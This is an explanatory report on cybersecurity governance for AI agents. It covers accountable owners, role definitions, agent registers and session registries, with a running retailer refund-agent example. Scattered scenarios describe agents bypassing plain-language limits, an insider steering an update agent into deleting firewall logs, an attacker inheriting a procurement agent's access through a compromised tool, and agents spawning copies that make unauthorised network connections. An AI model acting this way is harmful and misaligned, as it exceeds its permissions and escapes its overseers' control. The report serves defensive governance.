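# Named human owners, role hierarchies and session registries for AI agents in cybersecurity governance

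## AI agents, their accounts and the people around them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort security alerts and move money. To do this work, an agent needs access to other systems, as an employee would. In cybersecurity practice, an identifiable person should answer for each system an organisation runs, and organisations now apply this rule to agents. They keep a register of their agents, name an accountable owner for each one, and log each run in a session registry, so that an investigator can trace an action to a person.

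In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent. Lena Ortiz, a support clerk, starts a session and asks the agent to settle a customer's complaint. The agent works out what the retailer owes and may refund up to €200 without approval. It can also start a payments sub-agent. Tom Weber, a platform engineer, maintains the refund agent, and Priya Nair, head of customer support, owns it.

### What makes software an agent

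The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent's operating cycle. The agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch context from other resources, processes what comes back, may take an action, and returns a response. The exchange between the agent and its model can repeat many times before the agent acts. In the retailer's case, Lena's request is the instruction, the order record is context, and the refund is the action. The NIST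 project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, so it would not cover a chatbot that only quoted the returns policy to Lena.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human steps in. The refund agent has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy within it. The €200 threshold matches the arrangement IMDA calls "agent operates, human approves", in which staff step in only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.

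An agent instructed in plain language never to refund more than €200 may still do so, because a model can misread or bypass its instructions. IMDA advises organisations to prefer hard limits, which here would mean that the payments system rejects any larger refund the agent attempts. To do this, the payments system has to identify the agent and check what it is allowed to do.

### How an agent gets access

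Identity and access management is the set of practices and tools an organisation uses to control who, or what, may use its systems. It involves three operations. Identification establishes which account is making a request. Authentication checks the agent's credential (a key, token or certificate) to verify that the request comes from that account. Authorization looks up the account's permissions to determine what it may do. When the refund agent pays a customer €50, the payments system identifies the agent's account, verifies its token and finds a permission that covers the amount.

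Most of this machinery is older than today's agents. Booth and colleagues list the standards that NIST might adapt:

- OAuth governs how systems issue, protect and deliver the tokens that grant access.
- OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, carries information about who has logged in and what they have consented to.
- SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity.
- SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across many systems.

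The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, already relies on OAuth.

Programs have long had their own accounts. A service account, for example, lets a nightly backup job log in without a person present. Security teams call such an account a non-human identity, a term that covers any account or credential used by software rather than a person. The engineer who sets up the backup job can read its code, list the folders it opens, and grant it access to only those folders. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is harder to apply to an agent because it chooses its actions at run time. Booth and colleagues ask their readers how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

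The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by six security agencies from five countries, addresses the same difficulty. It notes that identical prompts can produce different actions, because model output involves chance and the surrounding context changes. In one of its scenarios, a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its permissions allow both. An ordinary patching script with the same permissions would have left the logs alone, because nobody had written log deletion into it. A service account's code limits how its permissions are used, but much of that limit disappears with an agent. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may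 be able to steer it.

IMDA observes that current authentication systems are typically designed for a single, unique individual, and that they work poorly when one agent acts for several users with different permissions or when agents start sub-agents. Authorization systems usually fix permissions in advance, but an agent's needs vary with the task. If the payments sub-agent sends money to the wrong customer, the chain behind the payment includes Lena's request, the refund agent's instruction and the sub-agent's credential. An investigator can learn very little from a payments log that records only the credential.

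The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, an identity with its own keys or certificates, rather than let it use a person's login or share a key with other agents. If the refund agent ran under Lena's login, the log would show her paying refunds that she never saw. A shared or long-lived key is also a good target for a thief, who can then act under the agent's name. IMDA adds that the organisation should record whether an agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular user.

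AI agents run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and the six agencies recommend that organisations manage them within the cybersecurity frameworks they already use rather than create a separate security discipline.

### Frameworks and their force

A cybersecurity framework is a set of goals, controls and roles that an organisation uses to decide how to protect its systems and to show others that it has done so. Some frameworks are laws, some are standards that an auditor can certify an organisation against, and many are advice.

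The European Union's AI Act defines "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems and attaches duties to each, as Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues note in *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, a 2026 comparison from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it, retain its logs and assign staff with the competence and authority to oversee it. Because the Act is law, an organisation that breaches these duties faces a regulator. A retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

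ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets its requirements. The penalty for falling short is losing the certificate, which may matter a good deal if customers insist on one. Shrestha and colleagues note that the standard leaves each organisation to decide which of its staff do what.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the six agencies' guidance and IMDA's framework are all voluntary, so a company can ignore them without penalty unless a contract or another rule makes them compulsory. Private organisations may also voluntarily use NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), a guide to managing risk in information systems, but the US Secretary of Commerce can make NIST standards binding on federal agencies.

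NIST also plans overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's project page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI since the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). However, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still write "AI".

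### The people around an agent

| Role | What the role involves | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Must answer for the agent's purpose, access and conduct, and can change or stop it | Priya Nair |
| Technical custodian | Builds, configures and maintains the agent for its owner | Tom Weber |
| Initiating user | Makes the request that starts a particular run | Lena Ortiz |
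| Authorizing official | In US federal practice, accepts the risk of operating a system | Nobody, since the retailer is not a federal agency |
| Supplier | Provides a model, platform or tool from outside the organisation | Any vendor from which the retailer buys one |

Real organisations divide these responsibilities in similar ways but use other names. IMDA published a case study of PwC Singapore, which has a "use case owner" for an agent system that drafts internal reports. This person remains accountable for the system's responsible use and confirms that it serves a legitimate business need. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the firm's AI Factory designs, builds and maintains the application. The use case owner's role corresponds to Priya's in the retailer example, and the AI Factory's to Tom's.

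In a US agency, Priya's job would resemble that of a mission or business owner, which NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lists separately from the authorizing official. This separation keeps the person who wants the system from also accepting its risk. The scheme is well documented, but NIST notes in a guide for new system owners that each organisation sets its own responsibilities and expectations for the system owner role.

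"Owner" is the word most likely to mislead. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's product for managing agents' identities, the "owner" is the technical administrator who handles configuration and credentials. The "sponsor" is the business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it is still needed. In Microsoft's terms, Tom would be the refund agent's owner and Priya its sponsor. An owner can also be another program instead of a person. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, but owners are optional. If a user creates the identity through an application without naming a sponsor, the system normally makes that user the sponsor, unless they hold certain administrator roles. Tom could therefore become accountable for a refund policy he has no say in, just because he created the agent's identity.

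These roles are also unclear in the research literature. Shrestha and colleagues cite a review of 61 studies of responsible AI governance, only five of which explicitly dealt with who does what, when and how. They borrow the phrase "ownership problem" to describe how responsibility then drifts between governing bodies, engineers and operators.

### Answering, doing and paying

Accountability means having to answer for something. Responsibility, as used here, means having the work to do. Legal liability means that someone found at fault under the law must pay or can be punished.

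Suppose the refund agent pays the same forty customers twice. Tom is responsible for finding and fixing the fault. Lena was responsible for using the agent as she was trained to and for reporting anything odd. Priya is accountable, which means she has to explain why the agent had its access, what checks were in place and whether it should keep running. The retailer initially bears the loss. Priya's name in the register does not determine whether the retailer can recover money from a supplier, which depends on their contract, or whether any employee faces a personal penalty, which depends on employment law and the facts.

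The six agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. Staff can then see who must act and who must explain, though a court need not follow the policy. For outside parties, IMDA advises organisations to set out in contracts how obligations are divided, especially for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. IMDA also states that an organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for the agent's actions, however many suppliers are involved.

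Security specialists also use "accountability" in another sense, which often causes confusion. NIST's glossary includes both. One entry, taken from rules for protecting cryptographic equipment and keys, says that an individual is answerable to proper authority for loss or misuse. Another describes a property of a system, that people can trace actions uniquely to an entity, which may be a program. An organisation can have excellent logs but no owner, or the reverse. For example, a log that ties each double payment to the refund agent's own key provides the technical kind of accountability but doesn't establish who has to explain the payments.

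### Testing the definition of owner

An accountable owner is an identified person who has to answer for the agent and is able to change or stop it. Some common arrangements meet only one of these two conditions.

A shared team mailbox is a useful contact address, but it cannot be an agent's owner because the owner must be a person. Suppose the retailer's register listed the support team's mailbox as the refund agent's owner. A question sent there on a Saturday night might not be seen until Monday, and then each reader could assume that a colleague was dealing with it.

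Published practice is looser than this. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, though somebody would still have to answer for the supervising agent. Microsoft accepts certain groups as sponsors, and every member of the group then has a sponsor's rights over the agent. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) restricts which types of group qualify, so that anyone asking "who is responsible for this agent?" gets a fast and reliable answer. But the answer is a list of members, any of whom may think another member is responsible. The advantage of a group is that it remains in place when a member leaves. The retailer can have that advantage and still meet the definition if it names Priya and records the team as her backup.

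**An outside contractor.** A contractor is an identified person, and the retailer can give one the power to stop an agent. Microsoft allows guest users, meaning people from outside the organisation, to be sponsors or owners. It is less clear whether a contractor is accountable for what the agent does. One who built the refund agent answers to the retailer for the quality of the work under the contract, but is a technical custodian because they usually have no authority over whether customers should get automatic refunds at all. An interim head of customer support on a six-month contract, who runs the department, reports to the retailer's executives and can withdraw the agent, meets the definition of a named human owner whether or not they are on the payroll.

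Shrestha and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that unclear roles let more powerful actors push responsibility onto contractors, users and subordinates. A register that lists contractors as owners may be a sign that this has happened.

A manager who answers for an agent but cannot switch it off is not its owner in the full sense. This person can attend the meeting and explain the double payments, but cannot stop the agent from making more. Microsoft's "manager" role is similar. Managers can see the agents that report to them and request access on behalf of those agents' user accounts, but an owner, sponsor or administrator has to modify or delete an agent.

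A person can have the power to stop an agent without having an engineer's access. Microsoft lets sponsors disable an agent but doesn't give them access to its settings. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can turn the agent back on. Priya also wouldn't need to be able to disable the agent herself if Tom's team had to carry out her order to stop it at any hour, without debating it first. If her order would wait in a ticket queue until Monday, she is in the same position as the manager.

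## Why security frameworks require an accountable human

Most security frameworks require an organisation to assign responsibility for its systems, accounts or risks. Several let it assign that responsibility to a post or a department, and few require it to name a person. Security professionals sometimes overstate the requirement as a general rule that every framework requires a named owner for every system.

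### What the main frameworks require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) includes three controls that concern ownership: AC-2 for accounts, CA-6 for permission to operate a system, and CM-8(4) for the inventory of a system's components. SP 800-37 covers the wider process of choosing and applying such controls.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and Annex A of its 2022 edition lists controls that a certified organisation must adopt or justify leaving out. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes a shorter list of practical safeguards, now in version 8.1. CIP-003 is one of the cybersecurity standards the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces on companies that run the power grid.

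| Text | Whom the organisation must identify | For what | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-2 | Account managers of its choice | Overseeing the accounts on a system | Yes, for US federal agencies |
| SP 800-53, CA-6 | A senior official | Accepting the risk and authorising the system to operate | Yes, for US federal agencies |
| SP 800-53, CM-8(4) | Individuals, by name, position or role | Administering a system's components | Yes, for federal systems in the highest impact category |
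| SP 800-37 | Individuals in set roles, including a system owner and an authorizing official | Managing a system's risk throughout its life | Yes, for US federal agencies |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A 5.9 | An owner, who may be an individual or a group | Information and the assets associated with it | Only as a condition of certification |
| CIS Control 5.5 | A department | Each service account | No |
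| NERC CIP-003 | One senior manager, by name | The company's compliance with NERC's cybersecurity standards | Yes, for the grid companies it covers |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | People with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Overseeing a high-risk AI system | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses |

CIP-003 is the only one of these texts that requires a named individual. The company must name one manager for its whole programme, not one for each system, and must document a change of manager within 30 days. The manager may delegate some decisions, and the company can record the delegate by name or by title.

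US federal practice comes closest to giving every system an owner. Each system has an authorizing official, who must be a government employee, and a system owner, who handles its development, operation and disposal. The authorizing official may delegate the preparatory work to a representative but must personally make and sign the authorization decision.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act allows more than one overseer, and an overseer need not be the person accountable for the system's purpose. The oversight duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

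Suppose the retailer applied three of these rules to its refund agent. Under CIS Control 5.5, it could enter "customer support" beside the agent's account, with a purpose and a review date. Under CM-8(4), it would identify Tom, because that control covers the people who administer a component, but it could list him only as "platform engineer". Under ISO/IEC 27001, it could name either Priya Nair or her department. The retailer could follow all three rules without recording that Priya answers for the refunds.

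An entry that records a post rather than a name stays correct when the holder of the post leaves. But an investigator who asks in December about a refund paid in March needs to know who was head of customer support in March. A post therefore identifies a person only if the organisation also keeps a dated record of who held it.

### What the guidance on AI adds

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, comments on what AI changes about each one. Its general comment on outcome GV.RR-02, which concerns roles, responsibilities and authorities, reads: "A human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system." This states the rule unusually directly, but it doesn't require the human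 to be named, and one human could apparently cover hundreds of systems.

The draft gives each outcome a separate priority for three areas of work. For GV.RR-02 they are:

- 3 for securing an organisation's own AI systems, where the organisation should decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do
- 1 for using AI in cyber defence, where it should assign responsibility for actions such as automated blocking
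- 2 for resisting attackers who use AI, where it should assign staff to strengthen its defences.

A 1 means high priority, a 2 marks what to do next, and a 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues define as generally important but perhaps less urgent. They warn that a 3 does not mean low priority, and they call the whole ranking subjective. Still, 3 comes last on the scale, which could have odd results. In a sample page from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the outcome on identities and credentials has priority 1 for securing AI systems. An organisation that worked strictly by number would give the refund agent its own traceable account before deciding who answers for the agent.

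NIST may drop the numbers. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and many readers found the scale unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in April, lists removal as the preferred option. One reason is that managers use such documents to justify budgets, and they might struggle to get money for something their organisation considers critical if the profile had put it in the lowest tier.

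NIST had planned the next draft for 2026. In mid-November, the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after the December 2025 one.

The papers for two further working sessions indicate what a new draft might contain. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on agents suggests that organisations define when a person must review an agent's action, set escalation paths, and periodically review each agent's permissions and delegated privileges. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on usability proposes linking each outcome to roles such as developer, deployer and end user, which would let an organisation show an auditor that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". NIST prefers this option, although it acknowledges that real job titles vary and fixed roles could make the profile more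 rigid. It also asks how organisations should spread accountability across their suppliers, but does not propose an answer.

The May 2026 joint guidance from six agencies calls explicit accountability an essential prerequisite for using agents. It tells operators to assign responsibility and accountability clearly for errors and other bad outcomes, but it doesn't require them to assign these to a single person or a named one.

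The case for an accountable human starts with the difficulty of explaining an agent's mistake. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, several agents cooperate to approve a payment, and the result is wrong. Each agent made part of the decision, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. If a retailer using these agents had to find the cause before it knew who was in charge, the faulty payments might continue for days. If the agents already have an owner, that person can stop them while engineers look for the cause.

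The agencies also advise that people, rather than the agent, decide in advance which actions need human approval. For example, the operator should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that a refund agent with access to customers' payments may already exceed.

The Australian Government's addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI says government agencies "must" assign human accountability for decisions that result from agentic systems. The explanatory text says only that a human "should" have that accountability, and lists measures an agency "may" take, such as making a human accountable even where an agent has decided autonomously over several steps. The addendum gives agents responsibilities, in the sense of tasks, but reserves accountability for people. It doesn't specify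 whether the accountable human should be an individual official or the holder of a post.

NIST has not yet published its planned control overlays for agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts agents last in a series of five publications, which NIST expects to complete in 2027. NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has collected over 500 responses on agent security to help with the agent overlay.

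The agent identity project that Booth and colleagues proposed is also at an early stage. Their concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NIST has since released a summary of the comments, and Booth (2026) continued a series of posts on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on the project's scope and feasibility.

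Even when finished, the project may not settle who owns an agent. One of its aims is to link agents to specific users. For a refund, that link would identify Lena, who started the session. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, proposes binding each agent's identity to "the user or system operating the agent", and that system could be another program. Neither link would necessarily identify Priya.

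### Why a person, and why only one

Most of these texts impose duties without justifying them, but the duties suggest the reasons. Someone has to accept the risk of running an agent, someone has to be reachable when it goes wrong, and someone has to remove its access when the business no longer needs it. Software cannot be punished for neglecting these duties, and people tend to neglect duties they share with a group.

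A well-run team could meet most of these needs. The only direct reason to choose one person is that groups tend to neglect shared duties, so the case for a single owner depends heavily on how strong that tendency is.

#### Accepting the risk

An agent can harm customers and cost its operator money, and those who build it would not always bear the loss. Someone with authority over the business purpose should therefore decide beforehand whether the benefit is worth the risk. Without this decision, an experiment can end up in production because nobody objected. The six agencies advise organisations to include only components that the system's owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of".

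Few owners could meet that standard for an agent. Its developers cannot list everything the model might do, and Priya is a support manager with no security training. Her signature could become a formality that reassures executives without making anything safer. A committee with an engineer, a lawyer and a fraud analyst would understand the risks better than she does.

Priya can make a sensible decision without predicting the agent's behaviour if other systems limit the damage. Suppose the payments system rejected any automatic refund over €200 and stopped after 300 refunds in a day. The agent could pay out at most 300 × €200 = €60,000 a day, whatever errors it made. Priya and the finance department can judge whether the retailer could bear that loss. Priya would also need to know which customer records the agent can read, because a cap on refunds would not prevent a data leak.

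A committee can still advise the accountable official. SP 800-37 similarly allows an authorizing official to delegate the analysis but not the decision. SP 800-53 also allows several officials to authorize a system jointly, for example when two agencies share it, so even federal practice does not always require a single signatory. The rules do require at least one official to accept a system's risk before it starts running.

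Acceptance also goes out of date. If Tom replaces the agent's model or connects it to a new tool, Priya's earlier decision may no longer cover what the agent can do. CA-6 requires agencies to renew authorisations at intervals they set. For an agent, renewing after each major change would probably be more useful than renewing on a fixed schedule.

#### Being reachable in an incident

When an agent misbehaves, responders need to find someone who knows what it is for and can decide whether to stop it. Similarly, NIST explains that CM-8(4) exists so that an organisation can contact the people concerned if a component is the source of a breach or needs to be recalled or replaced.

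But one named person, such as Priya, can't be available around the clock. A rota of engineers can, but even a rota may be too slow, since the six agencies warn that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring. If the refund agent started paying customers twice, an automatic cut-off might catch the fault after three payments, while the agent might make hundreds before anyone reached Priya.

This is a good reason not to make the owner the first responder. The cut-off and the rota should handle the first few minutes, but they don't settle whether refunds should stay off over a holiday weekend while thousands of customers wait, or whether the retailer should tell customers that it overpaid them. An on-call engineer can weigh the technical risk, but has no authority to trade it against the support department's costs and the customers' goodwill.

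Priya can settle much of this beforehand by giving the engineers standing permission to stop the agent, choosing a deputy, and deciding who may switch the agent back on. NIST suggests similar arrangements in its paper on agents, including a way to disable an agent's identity quickly and a check that the fix has worked before the agent resumes. Because someone must be reachable, there should be a rota, and one person who makes sure it exists and has clear instructions.

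#### Reviewing and retiring access

Permissions that made sense at launch can become dangerous later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

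A periodic review might have removed the access before the attacker used it. CIS Control 5.5 requires organisations to review their service accounts at least quarterly.

Human reviewers may not be the best protection. NIST warns about consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. A manager who has to confirm 200 permissions every quarter could easily do the same. Nobody has to remember to revoke credentials that expire after an hour, and software can flag a permission that an agent hasn't used for months.

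Organisations should automate as much of this as they can, but automation cannot establish whether an agent still has a purpose. If the refund agent has not used its access to gift-card balances since January, it may no longer need that access, or customers may mostly return gift cards after Christmas. Short-lived credentials also have a limit. They soon become useless to a thief, but if the system issues a new one whenever the agent requests one, the agent can run for years after the last person who wanted it has moved on.

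Priya is well placed to know whether the retailer still needs the agent, but less so to judge whether its access is too broad, because broad access saves her department time and any harm may fall on others. The retailer therefore has reason to make her the owner and have her confirm the agent's purpose, but it would do better to have someone in security challenge the permissions.

#### Sanctions

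Accountability usually implies that people or organisations can be penalised if they can't justify their conduct. A regulator can fine a company, and a company can discipline a manager. Tom can reconfigure or delete the refund agent, but that fixes the problem without giving the agent any reason to act differently beforehand. Unless the law made agents legal persons with assets of their own, a penalty for an agent's conduct would have to fall on a person or an organisation.

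It may be enough to hold an organisation accountable, without naming a person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger did not have to find out which employee was in charge of the chatbot, and knowing would have made no difference to his claim. The company was easier to find than any employee and better able to pay.

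Company accountability works well for compensation, and an injured customer should not have to depend on an internal register. To prevent the next error, however, executives also need to know whom to ask. A fine or an order gives the company a reason to fix its chatbot, but the company can act only through its staff. Naming Priya as the refund agent's owner tells executives whom to ask about it. This does not mean she should pay a penalty herself, and penalising an owner who had no power to change the agent would deter very little.

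#### Duties that belong to everyone

Psychologists call the weakening of individual responsibility in a group "diffusion of responsibility". In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

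The students were strangers with no assigned duties, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an office. A 2011 review of this research by Peter Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Colleagues who know each other and have practised for incidents may well do better than the students.

In March 2017, security staff at the credit agency Equifax emailed more than 400 employees about a serious flaw in a common piece of web software and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the company's portal for consumer disputes. Attackers got in through the portal and took data on about 148 million people.

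A 2018 report by the US House Oversight Committee blamed the breach partly on unclear lines of authority in Equifax's IT management. The US Government Accountability Office reported that an outdated mailing list kept the email from reaching the people who should have installed the fix, and that a later scan failed to detect the flaw. An accurate record of who was responsible for the portal would have helped with both the unclear authority and the outdated mailing list. Equifax dismissed an executive for not forwarding the email, but only after the data had been stolen.

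Naming one owner can lead other people to stop paying attention. If Priya is the named owner of the refund agent, her colleagues may not notice the problems she misses. Appointing a deputy reduces this risk, as does a rule that anyone may report a problem or ask for a shutdown.

A team can also reduce diffusion without taking the more drastic step of appointing a single owner. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993) reviewed dozens of experiments on people's tendency to put in less effort in groups, and found that it shrank or disappeared when others could identify each person's contribution. This suggests that a team could avoid the problem by giving each member a definite job. Tom would maintain the refund agent, a colleague in security would check its permissions, and a colleague in finance would watch the totals.

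A division of labour covers only the jobs that someone has thought of. Tom may assume that finance has set a daily cap on refunds, while finance assumes that Tom has built one into the agent. Both are doing their own jobs properly, but there is no cap. The best argument for a single owner is that someone should be responsible for finding such gaps and unable to say that the missing task was somebody else's.

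### Whether individual accountability improves conduct

An owner could have every duty clearly assigned and still make careless decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experimental research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to others. Accountability led to more careful and self-critical thinking only when people learned of it before they made up their minds and didn't know the audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed and interested in how they reached the decision. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to agree with it, while those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done.

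On this evidence, the timing of the questions matters at least as much as the name in the register. If Priya first has to explain the refund agent after it has paid forty customers twice, she has good reason to defend her earlier choices. If she expects a knowledgeable reviewer to ask her before launch how she set its limits, she is more likely to look for weaknesses while she can still fix them.

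Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. They can act against a manager personally if the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour.

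That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firms were giving their opinion to their own regulator and there was no comparable group of banks without the regime. The scheme's design may be more useful than the survey. Each name is tied to a written area of responsibility, and managers are judged by the steps they took. A retailer could copy both features by recording what Priya answers for and what it expects her to check. None of this research involved AI agents, and an agent's owner has less influence over each of its decisions than a manager has over those of trained staff.

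### Team and company ownership

Software companies often make a whole team responsible for a service, and there are good reasons to treat agents the same way. A team knows more than any of its members and can cover nights and holidays. Team ownership may also be more honest about who knows the agents, since a manager named as the owner of sixty could hardly know them all well, while the people who worked with each one every day would. Staff who don't fear personal blame may also report mistakes sooner.

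Company ownership is simpler to justify because the company already bears most of the legal and financial consequences. But the register would then list the same owner for every agent the retailer runs, so an investigator who looked up an agent's owner would learn nothing.

A team entry gives the investigator a place to start, but whether it is enough depends on how the team makes decisions. If Priya runs the support department that owns the refund agent, she can overrule her colleagues, ask for more staff and order a shutdown. That makes her the accountable owner in practice, even if the register names only the team.

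A team of equals is a harder case. Its members could agree that any one of them may stop the agent and that two must approve a restart, which would handle most emergencies. They would struggle more with less urgent questions, such as whether to narrow the agent's access when doing so would create more work for everyone. Each member could reasonably put off such a question, and no one in particular would have to explain the delay.

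The team could solve this by rotating ownership among its members each quarter and recording the date of each handover. Everyone would share the work and the knowledge, but one identifiable person would be accountable for the agent at any given time. That person would need the authority to act on this responsibility, including by switching the agent off when the other members would rather keep it running.

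## What counts as one agent, and what its register entry records

Before the retailer can name Priya Nair as owner of the refund agent, it has to decide what "the refund agent" includes. Tom Weber could define it as the AI model a supplier provides, the instructions and tools he added to the model, the installation that can reach live payments, or one of the copies running this morning. Each choice gives the register different entries and often different owners.

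### Five possible units

| Unit | In the refund example | What it makes easy | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's trained AI model | Finding every agent that a flaw in the model affects | The retailer's own decisions, such as the €200 threshold |
| Configuration | The prompt, tools and permission settings | Reviewing what the agent should do | Where it runs, and on whose data |
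| Deployment | The configuration installed for customer support, with its own account and live access | Finding who let the agent act, and switching it off | A change of model, or different uses by different staff |
| Running copy | One process on one server | Isolating a copy that misbehaves | The agent's purpose, and whether other copies share the fault |
| Session | One run, such as Lena Ortiz's request to settle a complaint | Explaining a single refund | Patterns across thousands of refunds |

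Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying model. If each model counts as one agent, the retailer now has a new agent without an owner, even though it handles the same refunds for the same customers. If each deployment counts as one agent, Priya still owns it, and a model version in the register would show her when to renew her acceptance of the risk, provided the supplier announces the change.

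Shared agents are harder to classify. A retailer's 300 employees might all use one general-purpose assistant, some to draft sales letters and others to rank job applicants. A register of sessions would identify a user for every run, but none of those users chose what the assistant can access. A register of deployments would show one owner, who could hardly answer for both uses. The retailer should give recruitment a separate deployment, with its own account, permissions and owner. If all 300 employees were clerks settling refunds, one deployment would be enough.

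If a colleague in the wholesale department copies the refund agent's configuration and connects it to wholesale accounts, a register that lists configurations will still have one entry. Priya would then answer for refunds she has never heard of. A register that lists deployments would have two entries, because the copy is a separate agent and needs its own owner. The copy's entry should also record where the configuration came from, so that Tom knows whom to warn if he finds a mistake in the prompt.

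The refund agent might also start ten payments sub-agents to clear a backlog, and all ten might finish within a minute. A register of running copies would need ten entries, all out of date a minute later. It is more practical to list the payments sub-agent once, under Priya's deployment, and record the individual runs in the session registry. If other agents used the same sub-agent, it would need its own entry, probably with an owner in finance.

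The deployment is the best unit for ownership in all four cases, because it has one purpose, one set of permissions and one way to switch it off. Its weakness is that the organisation decides where a deployment ends, so a retailer could register everything its support department runs as a single "customer service AI". One check is whether the owner could stop the registered agent without stopping unrelated work.

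### Identifying agents across companies

Within one company, a manager can decide where an agent begins and ends. This is much harder when agents from several companies work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines this problem through an invented scenario in which a user lets an assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

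Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human principal, the person the agent acts for. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves.

They consider thin identification insufficient because an agent may cause harm that its owner could not reasonably have prevented. When an employee commits a crime for private reasons, the law can punish the employee, not just the employer. A penalty also has to fall on the right target. If one identical twin always takes the blame for the other, the guilty twin has no reason to stop. If the twins share all their goals, punishing only one of them also fails, because they can move their money to the twin who isn't punished.

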